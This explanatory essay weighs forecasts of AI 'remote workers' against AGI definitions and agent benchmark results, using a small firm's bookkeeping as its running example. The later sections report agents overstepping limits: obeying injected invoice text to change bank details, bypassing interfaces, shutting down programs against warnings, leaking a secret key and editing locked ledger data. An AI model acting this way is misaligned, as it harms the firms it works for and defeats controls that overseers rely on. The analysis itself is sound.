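# AI Remote Workers and the Forecast of Artificial General Intelligence by the 2030s

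## What the forecast says and what counts as a remote worker

An AI remote worker is a software system that can do a computer-based job when given the access and briefing a new employee gets, without a person redoing its work. Several AI developers and forecasters expect such systems to be able to do most jobs that people can do from a home computer within about a decade, and some expect this much sooner. They often link the forecast to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary widely.

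A bookkeeper who keeps a small firm's accounts from home is a good test case, because the job is ordinary and mostly done on a screen. She records invoices and payments, checks them against the bank statement, writes to the owner about any that make no sense, and closes the books each month. If the forecast is right, software will be able to do all of this and most of what other remote workers do.

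### From language model to agent

These systems run on language models, which are very large neural networks that developers train to predict text. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI progress, describes this training. Early on, the network can do little more than make reflex-like predictions, such as "you" after "Pleased to meet". After training on roughly an internet's worth of text, it encodes a vast amount of knowledge, because knowledge helps with prediction. Developers then train it further to respond to instructions, which produces the kind of model used in chatbots.

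A chatbot only returns text. A bookkeeper who pastes a bank statement into one may get a good answer, but she still has to open the accounts program, enter the figures and write to the supplier herself. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a browser, files and programs, to reach a goal. At each step, the model receives the goal and a record of the earlier steps, and outputs the next action. Ordinary software then carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Some agents can also operate a program the way a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard, which developers call computer use. This matters for bookkeeping because an agent may have no other way to use a small firm's accounts program.

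The software around the model, which supplies the tools, instructions, working loop and any memory, is called the scaffold. It can make a large difference to an agent's score, so the score measures the model and scaffold together. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay on the decade ahead, reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real software-engineering tasks, and that the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent, raised this to 14–23%.

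Most of these agents are cloud-hosted, meaning the model runs on the provider's servers and the customer reaches it over the internet. The provider can start, stop and update copies centrally. A firm that needs a second bookkeeper in the last week of the tax year could start a second copy and stop it afterwards. However, a faulty update would reach every client's books at the same time.

### Three statements of the forecast

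Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay did much to popularize the phrase "drop-in remote worker". *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that OpenAI had fired him that April and that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. His financial stake in the forecast is a reason to check his argument, but not to dismiss it.

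Part of his case extrapolates growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The rest is about what he calls "unhobbling", the removal of obvious obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He thought a chatbot would turn into a coworker once developers removed three of these obstacles.

One problem is onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, who knows nothing of the company's documents, conversations or code. He expected developers to fix this by letting models take in far more text at once, so that a model could learn about a company by reading, as a new hire does over the first month.

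The next is time to think. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and works 40 hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, the equivalent of a few minutes of thought. A model that could use millions coherently would do the equivalent of months of work on one project.

The last is computer use, which would let the model join video calls, send messages, read shared files and run the firm's own programs. Together, these would produce an agent that a company could onboard like a human hire and that could work independently for weeks to complete a project. The essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, describes a change from a tool to something closer to a replacement for a remote worker, which Aschenbrenner expected around 2027.

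Aschenbrenner also predicted that companies might underuse the intermediate models and then automate many jobs rather suddenly. Models short of the drop-in worker take a lot of tedious effort to fit into a firm's routines, whereas a firm already knows how to take on a remote employee. This prediction depends on the agent fitting in as an employee would. If the bookkeeping agent needs specially prepared files and a special checking procedure, the firm still has to do tedious work to fit it in. Aschenbrenner allowed that developers might get stuck with "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers", and that regulation or social choice could slow the rollout in medicine and law.

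Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a more demanding definition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use every interface available to a person working virtually, and it takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

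The remote-worker forecast could come true even if Amodei's failed, because matching a small firm's invoices does not require a Nobel laureate's ability. The date in his essay, possibly within a year or two and possibly much later, is therefore a poor guide to when software could do a bookkeeper's work. If Amodei's forecast came true, the remote-worker forecast would be likely to as well, since a system with all the properties on his list could do nearly any remote task. However, the list does not explicitly include learning a particular firm's practices over months, which an employer would want from a bookkeeper more than the ability to prove unsolved theorems.

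*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes the idea as a sequence of products. In mid-2025 its agents take requests such as opening a budget spreadsheet and adding up the month's expenses, but often bungle them. In early 2026 the leading agent of a fictional company, OpenBrain, is like a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. By June 2027 OpenBrain has Amodei's country of geniuses running internally. In July 2027, in a chapter headed "The Cheap Remote Worker", the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is ten times cheaper than its best model and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

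In that chapter, companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers. Credible startups promise to disrupt almost every other white-collar profession, and business is better than ever for consultants who help companies integrate AI. Even in this very fast scenario, most occupations have not yet switched to agents when a capable one goes on sale. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median dates were somewhat later.

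### Why remote work, and how much of it there is

All three statements focus on computer work because it needs no robot. Aschenbrenner expected robotics to take longer, and Amodei's powerful AI has no body, although it can control laboratory equipment and existing robots through a computer. A remote employee already does the job by receiving text, sound and images and sending back messages, files and mouse clicks. An agent can use the same inputs and outputs, and the employer already has a way to assign work to someone it never sees.

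Digital work also leaves records, which developers can use to train agents and to check them. A year of bookkeeping, for example, leaves thousands of entries that somebody has checked against a bank balance, while a year of plumbing leaves far fewer records. In *AI 2027*, the developer pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks.

The usual measure of how much work this covers comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), which examined how much of the economy could carry on under social distancing during the pandemic. The paper classified every US occupation by whether it could be done at home, then combined the results with employment counts. It found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home and that these jobs accounted for 46% of all US wages, so the average job in this group pays about 45% more than the average job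 outside it. Dingel and Neiman also applied the classification to 85 other countries and found lower shares of such jobs in poorer economies.

These figures estimate where people can work, not what AI can do. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home. The figure can overstate what AI can do, because a job that can be done from home may still depend on a client's wish to deal with a person. It can also understate what AI can do, because it leaves out the desk work in on-site jobs, such as a warehouse manager's stock accounts. In their column on the estimate for CEPR, a network of economists, they also warned against reading the share of jobs as a share of output, because home-based and on-site jobs depend on each other. For example, a bookkeeper's work is valuable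 only while other people make and deliver the goods.

### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates the charter to 2018. The definition is economic and loose. If wages measure value and all work counts, a system that outperformed people at every job Dingel and Neiman estimate can be done from home, and at nothing else, would cover 46% of US wages, just short of "most". It might meet the definition if it also outperformed people at the desk work within on-site jobs. The charter also does not specify which humans the system must outperform.

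The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, needed a definition that panellists could forecast. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it does not rise if professionals improve. Meeting it would be demanding for bookkeeping alone, and a system that falls short in any one occupation fails. The definition also varies within the report, since a footnote replaces the 90th percentile with "top human performance" and 90% of tasks with "the vast majority".

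*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by mental ability rather than economic effect. A system qualifies if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence, and gives each a tenth of the total score, with 100% counting as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories and zero on the part of the memory-retrieval test that checks for made-up facts. An employer hiring a bookkeeper would care more about those two zeros than about the full marks in mathematics.

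We can compare the definitions by asking how each would classify an imaginary agent. Given a full written briefing, this agent does desk tasks in every computer-based occupation somewhat better than the average professional, at a tenth of the cost, but it retains nothing from one assignment to the next.

- Under OpenAI's charter the verdict is open. The agent outperforms ordinary professionals at a great deal of valuable work, but someone has to write the briefings, and it is unclear whether that is "highly autonomous" or whether desk work is "most" work.
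- Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition it is not AGI, because better than average is not better than the 90th percentile. It passes the cost condition easily.
- Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues it is not AGI. Even with full marks for everything else, it loses the tenth of the score that belongs to long-term memory storage.

If the developer gave the AI worker a memory as good as a person's, and its other nine scores were full, it would meet the psychometric definition of AGI but still not the forecasters' definition. If the developer instead raised all its work to the 90th percentile without adding the memory, it might meet the forecasters' definition, provided briefings are allowed, but not the psychometric one.

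Papers also disagree about whether to average abilities at all. *A Definition of AGI* adds its ten scores, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, except at the very top of the scale. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficit in a single ability usually impairs a person as a whole, and it recomputes the totals with different rules of averaging. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but the geometric average, which multiplies the ten and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of the scores is zero. As a measure of ability to do a job, the ordinary average is too high and the geometric average too low. A bookkeeper with full marks on everything except memory, who forgets every instruction overnight, would score 90% on the first and zero on the second. She would be of some use, but much less than 90% as useful as a bookkeeper who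 remembers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) avoids a single total and plots a profile of ten faculties against a sample of people, which shows whether a system is above the sample's median on every one.

A high score on such tests does not show that a system can do a job, just as a well-educated adult cannot work as a bookkeeper without learning bookkeeping. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they leave out specialised economic know-how and that their score does not directly predict automation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes a similar criticism of a widely cited AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the question requires progress in robotics, which a remote worker does not need, but not the ability to carry out long tasks. A system could therefore meet the question's criteria and still be unable to do most remote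 jobs.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a comparable exercise on a real claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Aguilera Briones could not reach a verdict under economic definitions because evidence that the systems were actually substituting for labour was lacking. The paper is one author's scoring of other people's definitions, and nobody has yet repeated it independently, but the gap it identifies in the economic case is real, because success on tasks does not show that an employer can do without the person who used to perform them.

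### Task, project, job, occupation

"AI will be able to do remote work" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the last. The bookkeeper example helps distinguish them.

The weakest claim is that an agent can do a task. For example, it can match a bank statement to a folder of invoices. Someone has already chosen the task, gathered the files and decided what counts as a right answer, and a test with an answer key can show whether the agent succeeds.

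Completing a project requires more of the agent, which has to close the month's books by entering and matching every transaction, finding out why any totals disagree, and delivering a balance sheet that the owner can use as it stands. Small error rates add up over this much work. If the month has 200 transactions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Bookkeeping checks catch some errors, such as a wrong amount that makes the ledger disagree with the bank record, but they miss a repair booked as an equipment purchase because the amount is correct. Evidence that an agent can complete projects therefore has to come from people who know the trade comparing its whole deliverables with a professional's.

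To keep the job, the agent has to close the books every month as the firm changes, and apply in March what the owner explained in January. In a similar sample question from *A Definition of AGI*, the tester asks for a balance sheet in a new format that the tester and the system discussed earlier in the week. The agent must also notice work that nobody has assigned and know when to stop and ask, for instance when an email from a "supplier" announces new bank details. A one-off test, however hard, cannot show that an agent can do all this. Aschenbrenner claims that his drop-in worker could do it in nearly all remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is strict, but it counts tasks and lets a system fail a tenth of them, which may include tasks the job depends on.

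The strongest claim, that agents replace bookkeepers across the economy, depends on firms as much as on software. If an agent satisfied the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but cost four times a bookkeeper's wage, hardly any firm would switch. Even if agents were cheap, some owners might still want a person to answer for the accounts. The claim can also come partly true without the one before it. If agents take over the matching and data entry, a practice with ten bookkeepers might keep four to handle the exceptions and the clients, even though no agent does a bookkeeper's whole job. Only employment and hiring figures can show how far replacement has gone.

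Working from home is a precedent for the gap between what firms can do and what they actually do. Dingel and Neiman judged that people could do 37% of jobs from home, but just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic, according to census figures cited by Chicago Booth.

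## What an agent needs in order to do a remote job

To keep the bookkeeper's job, an agent has to handle ordinary working days, most of which involve more than bookkeeping. A day at the end of September shows what each part of the system does.

### One working day

The owner emails at nine o'clock to request the month's books and ask whether the firm can afford a van. The scaffold checks the inbox, starts a session and assembles one long text from the agent's standing instructions, its list of tools, the email and any notes from earlier months that look relevant. The model receives this text and returns a first action. It retains nothing between calls, so the text must include everything specific to this firm every time.

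The agent's first action is to open the bank statement. The firm's files and accounts program are on a virtual machine, a computer with its own desktop and disk that runs as software on a server. A control program on that machine carries out the model's clicks and keystrokes and sends back a screenshot. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold for long tasks that also lets the model run text commands on the virtual machine, which is a much quicker way to search 300 invoices than opening each one.

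The model finds a payment of $1,240 on the statement and returns an action that matches it to an invoice. The virtual machine carries out the action, the scaffold returns a new screenshot, and the model has to determine from it whether the entry went through. Closing the month's books takes hundreds of these rounds.

Around eleven, a $900 payment matches nothing. The model writes a question, and the scaffold sends it to the owner, who is driving. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, says that OpenAI's agent software, Codex, can ask a question and carry on with work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes a sensible assumption, but it waits if the decision is consequential. Meanwhile, the agent records the open question in a memory store, which is a set of files or a database that sits outside the model and outlasts the session.

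In the afternoon the agent sends the balance sheet and prepares the month's supplier payments. If its bank login has permission to prepare payments but not to release them, the bank will refuse a release whatever the model outputs.

The owner then replies that the "boiler repair" was a new boiler and belongs under equipment. The scaffold saves the correction so that October's session can start with it. The model itself has not changed, and researchers disagree about whether notes like this can substitute for learning from experience.

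The day involves seven requirements, and an agent can fail each of them in a way that an employer would notice sooner or later.

| Requirement | What failure looks like in the bookkeeper's job |
|---|---|
| Computer use | The agent clicks "Save" just as a pop-up covers the button, and the entry never reaches the ledger |
| Gathering context nobody wrote down | It books the owner's phone bill entirely to the firm, though half has always been private |
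| Staying coherent over days | On Thursday it pays an invoice that it identified as a duplicate on Monday |
| Checking its own work | It sends a balance sheet that does not agree with the bank |
| Communicating with colleagues | The owner asks a quick question about last year, and the agent drops the month's close to answer it |
| Resisting malicious instructions | It changes a supplier's bank details because a line of text inside an invoice told it to |
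| Keeping within its authority | The program refuses an entry in a closed month, so it edits the program's data file directly |

### Operating the software

The most detailed evidence on computer use comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a test that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators published in June 2026. Their earlier test, OSWorld, was no longer informative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of it, but the median task took a person only about two minutes.

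The new test has 108 tasks, which take humans a median of about 1.6 hours. Each agent works on a real desktop in a virtual machine, mostly through screenshots, and can take up to 500 steps. Live websites change and block automated visitors, so the developers built their own copies of 31 services, including email, banking and team chat. They filled these with consistent records for an imaginary user. New messages arrive during some tasks. In others, the agent can ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that answers only from a fixed set of facts.

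One task resembles a bookkeeper's work. The agent must read a PDF guide to the account codes, then submit an expense claim in an old reimbursement system. It must pick the right amount from a receipt that shows several, trace the charges through email and a bank account, and find an employee number that appears only in a previous claim. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working. Some of the evidence is also inconsistent, and the agent should ask about this before submitting.

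A grading program then checks the final state of the machine against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, this produces two scores. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied. The checkpoints carry different weights. In a talk reported in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), project leader Mengqi Yuan explained that entering a name correctly might earn little, while the figure the whole task depends on earns much more.

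Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, the best result in the paper, with a partial score of 54.8%. The full-completion rate should matter more to an employer, because if the agent gets most of an expense claim right, somebody still has to find the part that is wrong and may have to redo much of the claim.

The result depends partly on the scaffold. When the developers let Claude Opus 4.7 issue several actions per turn instead of one, the share of tasks it fully completed rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, with no change to the model. This is a small example of what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling".

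Models also fully completed fewer of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model plotted in the paper completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Closing a month's books, even for a small firm, would probably take a person longer than that.

Short tasks could also be hard. Only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for the agents. In one short task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. A person closes it easily, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks.

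### Later scores

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so the nearest equivalent for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, not 20.6%. Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and took them from the August release of the test rather than the June one. The closest comparison in OpenAI's table is with Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the same subset, about two points below Astra.

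We also cannot convert a partial score into a completion rate. Steel, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists an agent from the company Simular with a higher partial score than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 but a lower rate of full completion. The table below adds figures from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page as of November 2026. Snorkel AI, a data company, supported the project.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
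|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers, June release |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset of the August release |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular's own report, via Steel |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own report, August release, via Steel |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own report, with modified tasks and grading, via Steel |
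| Claude Opus 5, first entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |

The two entries for Opus 5 differ by 13 points despite having the same effort setting and tools, and the leaderboard does not explain why. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 108 tasks, so each entry either averages several runs or leaves some tasks out. The figures for Fable 5.1 also conflict, since Yuan said in her talk that it fully completed more than 45% of the tasks. The best systems probably went from completing about a fifth of the tasks in June to between 30% and 45% by November, which is fast progress but still left most of the tasks unfinished.

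The scores may be somewhat too low. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five earlier tests and concluded that 15.3% were not the agent's fault, because the grader had rejected a valid answer or the task was impossible. For the older OSWorld, the share was 17.5%. If the same share of its failures on OSWorld 2.0 were mis-scored, Opus 4.8 would really have completed about a third of the tasks. That estimate is probably too high, because OSWorld 2.0's developers had two people work through every task and looked for this kind of error. Dong and colleagues also examined only failures, so they could not tell how often graders pass bad work.

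A bigger doubt is whether the tasks represent a profession well. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials and documentation. Yuan said the test leaves out the specialist software used in medicine, law and finance. The best listed system had a pass rate of 25.1% on Snorkel AI's separate test of financial workflows, which requires agents to gather evidence and comply with rules.

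### Context that nobody wrote down

The paper attributes few of the failures to clicking or coding. The agents did worst when they had to infer something the instructions left out, keep track of many items, or resolve a conflict between two sources. A new bookkeeper faces the same difficulties in her first week and handles them by looking at how her predecessor recorded things and asking about the rest.

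Agents can look things up, but in this test they often guessed when they should have asked. In one task, an application for a student-visa document lacks evidence of the student's finances. The weaker agents submitted the form incomplete, although they could have asked the simulated user for the missing evidence.

OpenAI says that Astra is better at this, filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. That is the right rule, but it is hard to apply because the agent must first suspect that there is something to ask about. Nothing on a phone bill in the firm's name suggests that half of it is private, but the previous year's ledger does, so an agent that reads old records first will need to ask fewer questions. A simulated user also replies at once, whereas a real owner who gets nine questions in a morning may start to doubt that the agent is useful.

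### Memory and the context window

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Claude Opus 5 has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Aschenbrenner expected large context windows to solve onboarding.

A million-token context window can hold several long books, but agents fill it quickly. In its best run on OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 produced an average of 224,000 tokens per task. If a scaffold kept all of this output, the window would be full after four or five tasks, which is roughly seven hours of human work at the median task length and far less than a month of bookkeeping. The screenshots and documents that the model also has to read would fill it sooner.

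The usual remedy is compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of the session, and the scaffold replaces the full history with it. Suppose the owner has explained that a supplier sent the same bill twice, under two different numbers, and that the second must not be paid. The summary might keep only "resolved query with supplier". This is accurate, but the agent could later find the second bill, see that it is unpaid and has a valid number, and pay it.

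Summaries tend to lose this kind of detail because the model has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. They usually keep conclusions but often omit the reasons for them and the record of failed attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed. The losses also accumulate, since the second summary is partly a summary of the first.

OpenAI introduced a different arrangement in Codex with Astra, at first as an experimental option. The agent keeps running notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search the old windows for details that its notes omit. The agent could catch the duplicate bill by searching for the supplier's name before paying, but it would have little reason to search if its notes contained no trace of the problem. A scaffold could address this by running the search automatically before every payment.

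Keeping text within the window does not guarantee that the model will use it. Yuan described agents that read a number in the first few steps and got it wrong by step 300. Newer models are much better at finding a passage when asked for it. On a test that hides eight similar items in a conversation of 512,000 to 1 million tokens and asks for a particular one, OpenAI reports 96.3% for Astra and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test does not measure whether a model remembers something without being asked, as a bookkeeper has to do with the duplicate bill.

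Notes also go out of date. In a purchase-order task from OSWorld 2.0, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents kept following the old instructions. An agent with a good memory store would make the same mistake if it saved the first rule and never replaced it.

### Checking the work

Of the 122 failures that Dong and colleagues judged genuine, more came from planning and poor checking than from hitting the wrong control. Similarly, agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. Extra time did not help much if they did not use it to check their work. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5's partial score was 46.7% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.5% with a limit of 500.

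One remedy is to give the agent definite criteria to check its work against. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces guidance for the model Claude Fable 5 that recommends supplying success criteria, and Anthropic's agent products have a setting for them. Bookkeeping suits this well because the closing balance has to equal the bank's figure to the cent and every payment needs a document. However, these checks would not catch the misclassified boiler.

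An employer also needs the agent to get the same task right every month. OpenAI's later model GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, and it answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, and a client who received only one of the five answers could not tell whether the question was one the model had answered correctly every time.

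### Messages, malicious text and authority

Communication is harder than it sounds because everything reaches the model as text or images in the same input, whether from the owner, a colleague or a stranger's invoice. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes mistook a message sent during a task for a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that Astra does this less.

It also creates an opening for fraud. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an order to change the supplier's bank details, written in white text on a white invoice. Human bookkeepers fall for false invoices too, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others, and a provider may be running thousands of them for different firms.

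Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection. On other safety tests, for coding and computer use, it scored between two of its predecessors. Even a very low failure rate would be dangerous if the agent could move money without human approval, because an attacker can send as many invoices as they like. A bank rule requiring a person to approve every new payee limits the loss even when an attack succeeds.

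Permissions help less when the agent looks for a way around them. *OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks, for instance by pulling data directly from a web page's internals. One agent that met an unexpected prompt repeatedly shut down the office program and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. Another published a project with a secret access key still in its files. Some of these shortcuts are harmless, and a programmer might take them too. But in an accounts program, the visible interface contains the controls that stop anyone from altering a month the accountant has already signed off.

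Developers have made measurable progress here, on their own tests. OpenAI ran its models on computer tasks it had chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 22.0% of cases and Astra, a newer model, in 2.4%. When OpenAI added an automatic reviewer that can refuse an action, Sol's rate fell to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. The reviewer therefore reduced Sol's rate almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra would have. These figures come from the company that sells the models. Its agents have also exceeded their authority outside such tests, in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

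### Teams of agents

Some of these problems look easier with more than one agent. A coordinating agent can split the month's close, give each bank account to a separate worker, and pass the results to a reviewer. The workers can run at the same time, and each has its own context window, so none has to hold the whole month. The reviewer also starts without the workers' plans, which should help because in the purchase-order task, later evidence often failed to change an early decision once it had become part of an agent's plan.

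Teams of agents have outscored single agents, but on a task that suits teams. R&D World (2026) reports scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, and Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. The team of Mythos 5 agents therefore missed a little over half as many questions as the single agent. Searching is easy to divide because each agent can look in a different place and only one needs to succeed. There is less evidence that teams help with office work, and Steel notes that OpenAI did not report an OSWorld 2.0 score for the multi-agent version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

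Bookkeeping is harder to divide. When the firm moves $5,000 from its current account to its savings, the transfer appears on two statements. If two workers each see only one statement, one may record an expense and the other an income, though the firm had neither. To prevent this, they have to send each other summaries, which lose information as compaction does. If the reviewer sees only the finished books, it has no record that the owner approved an odd-looking payment. It could read everything the workers read, but the firm would then pay for nearly all of that reading twice.

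A second agent is a weaker check than a second person if both agents run on the same model. Accountants have one person prepare a payment and another approve it because the two are unlikely to make the same mistake or fall for the same fraud. Two copies of one model may well do both, so a firm that wants this protection would need a different model or the owner to approve payments.

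## Whether current systems can learn on the job

The owner's correction about the new boiler went into a note but did not change the model. A human bookkeeper would have learned a little from it, and after a few dozen corrections she would start to guess how this owner wants things done, including things the owner has never mentioned. In his June essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that this difference keeps AI systems from working as real employees, even when they are good at the tasks.

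Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own show. They were meant to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These are short text tasks that ought to suit a language model, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. He went on paying people to do the work. His argument has four steps:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they improve. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies, and this matters more than raw intelligence.
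2. A deployed model does not improve with use.
3. Prompts, notes and summaries cannot make up for this.
4. So a model can do many of a job's tasks fairly well and still be a poor employee.

Patel's claim about notes is the most open to dispute, and he supports it with an analogy. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. Nobody will learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they become. He had seen something similar with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the compacted summary left out the reason for it.

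Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He disagreed with Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had been on his podcast. Bricken had said that even if progress stalled, developers could collect enough data on each white-collar job to automate it within five years. Patel's 25% is a guess, and his evidence comes from one person's editorial work, judged largely by his own taste.

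### How much people learn in the post

Learning on the job matters more in some jobs than in others. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting under Patel's essay, wrote that the systems of 2025 failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. In software engineering, he wrote, they could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at working as agents. He accepted that learning might well be the limit in podcast editing. The OSWorld 2.0 results fit his view, since agents there failed at tasks of an hour or two, which are too short to depend on months of experience.

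Patel put the argument to Anthropic's chief executive in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. Amodei replied that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it has not worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programming is unusual, because a codebase already holds much of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his view that an agent has learned the job from its context window if it can read the codebase and then do what a new engineer needs six months to learn.

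I think Amodei wins the exchange about programming, but it doesn't settle how much of other jobs has been, or could be, written down. Much of bookkeeping has been or could be. The ledger shows how the firm treated every past item, and most of the owner's corrections fit in a sentence, such as "half of the phone bill is private". A video editor's sense of what will hold an audience takes longer to explain, and the editor may be unable to explain it at all. Patel's experience therefore probably makes the problem look worse than it is for jobs like bookkeeping.

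Even a well-documented firm leaves some knowledge unwritten. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that firms have to guide their AI models repeatedly, as they would new employees, because the know-how stays in a few experts' heads. Devotion is a start-up that wants to sell a remedy, software meant to learn a firm's practices and refine each prompt before it reaches the main model. Patel considers a similar method too weak. Devotion's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, thinks the problem lies mainly in how developers design and deploy these systems and is not necessarily a limit of their architecture.

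### Learning within the context window

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while customers use it. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, named continuous learning as an unsolved problem, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. But models do adapt within a session, as Patel himself noticed. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, it began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost this improvement when the session ended.

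Amodei thinks longer sessions could do much of what Patel wants. He describes learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job, and he estimates that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. To lengthen the context window, a developer has to train the model on longer texts and find enough chip memory to serve them. Amodei regards both as engineering problems. Patel pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. Users also reported worse results when a window was very full.

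Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. To hold all of it, a context window would need about 6 million tokens at Aschenbrenner's rate of 240,000 a week, which is six times the window of Claude Opus 5. At the rate Opus 4.8 produced text on OSWorld 2.0, it would need roughly 150 million. An agent does not need to keep everything it writes, so the practical figure could be much lower. Still, unless windows grow a great deal, agents will have to keep relying on summaries and searches.

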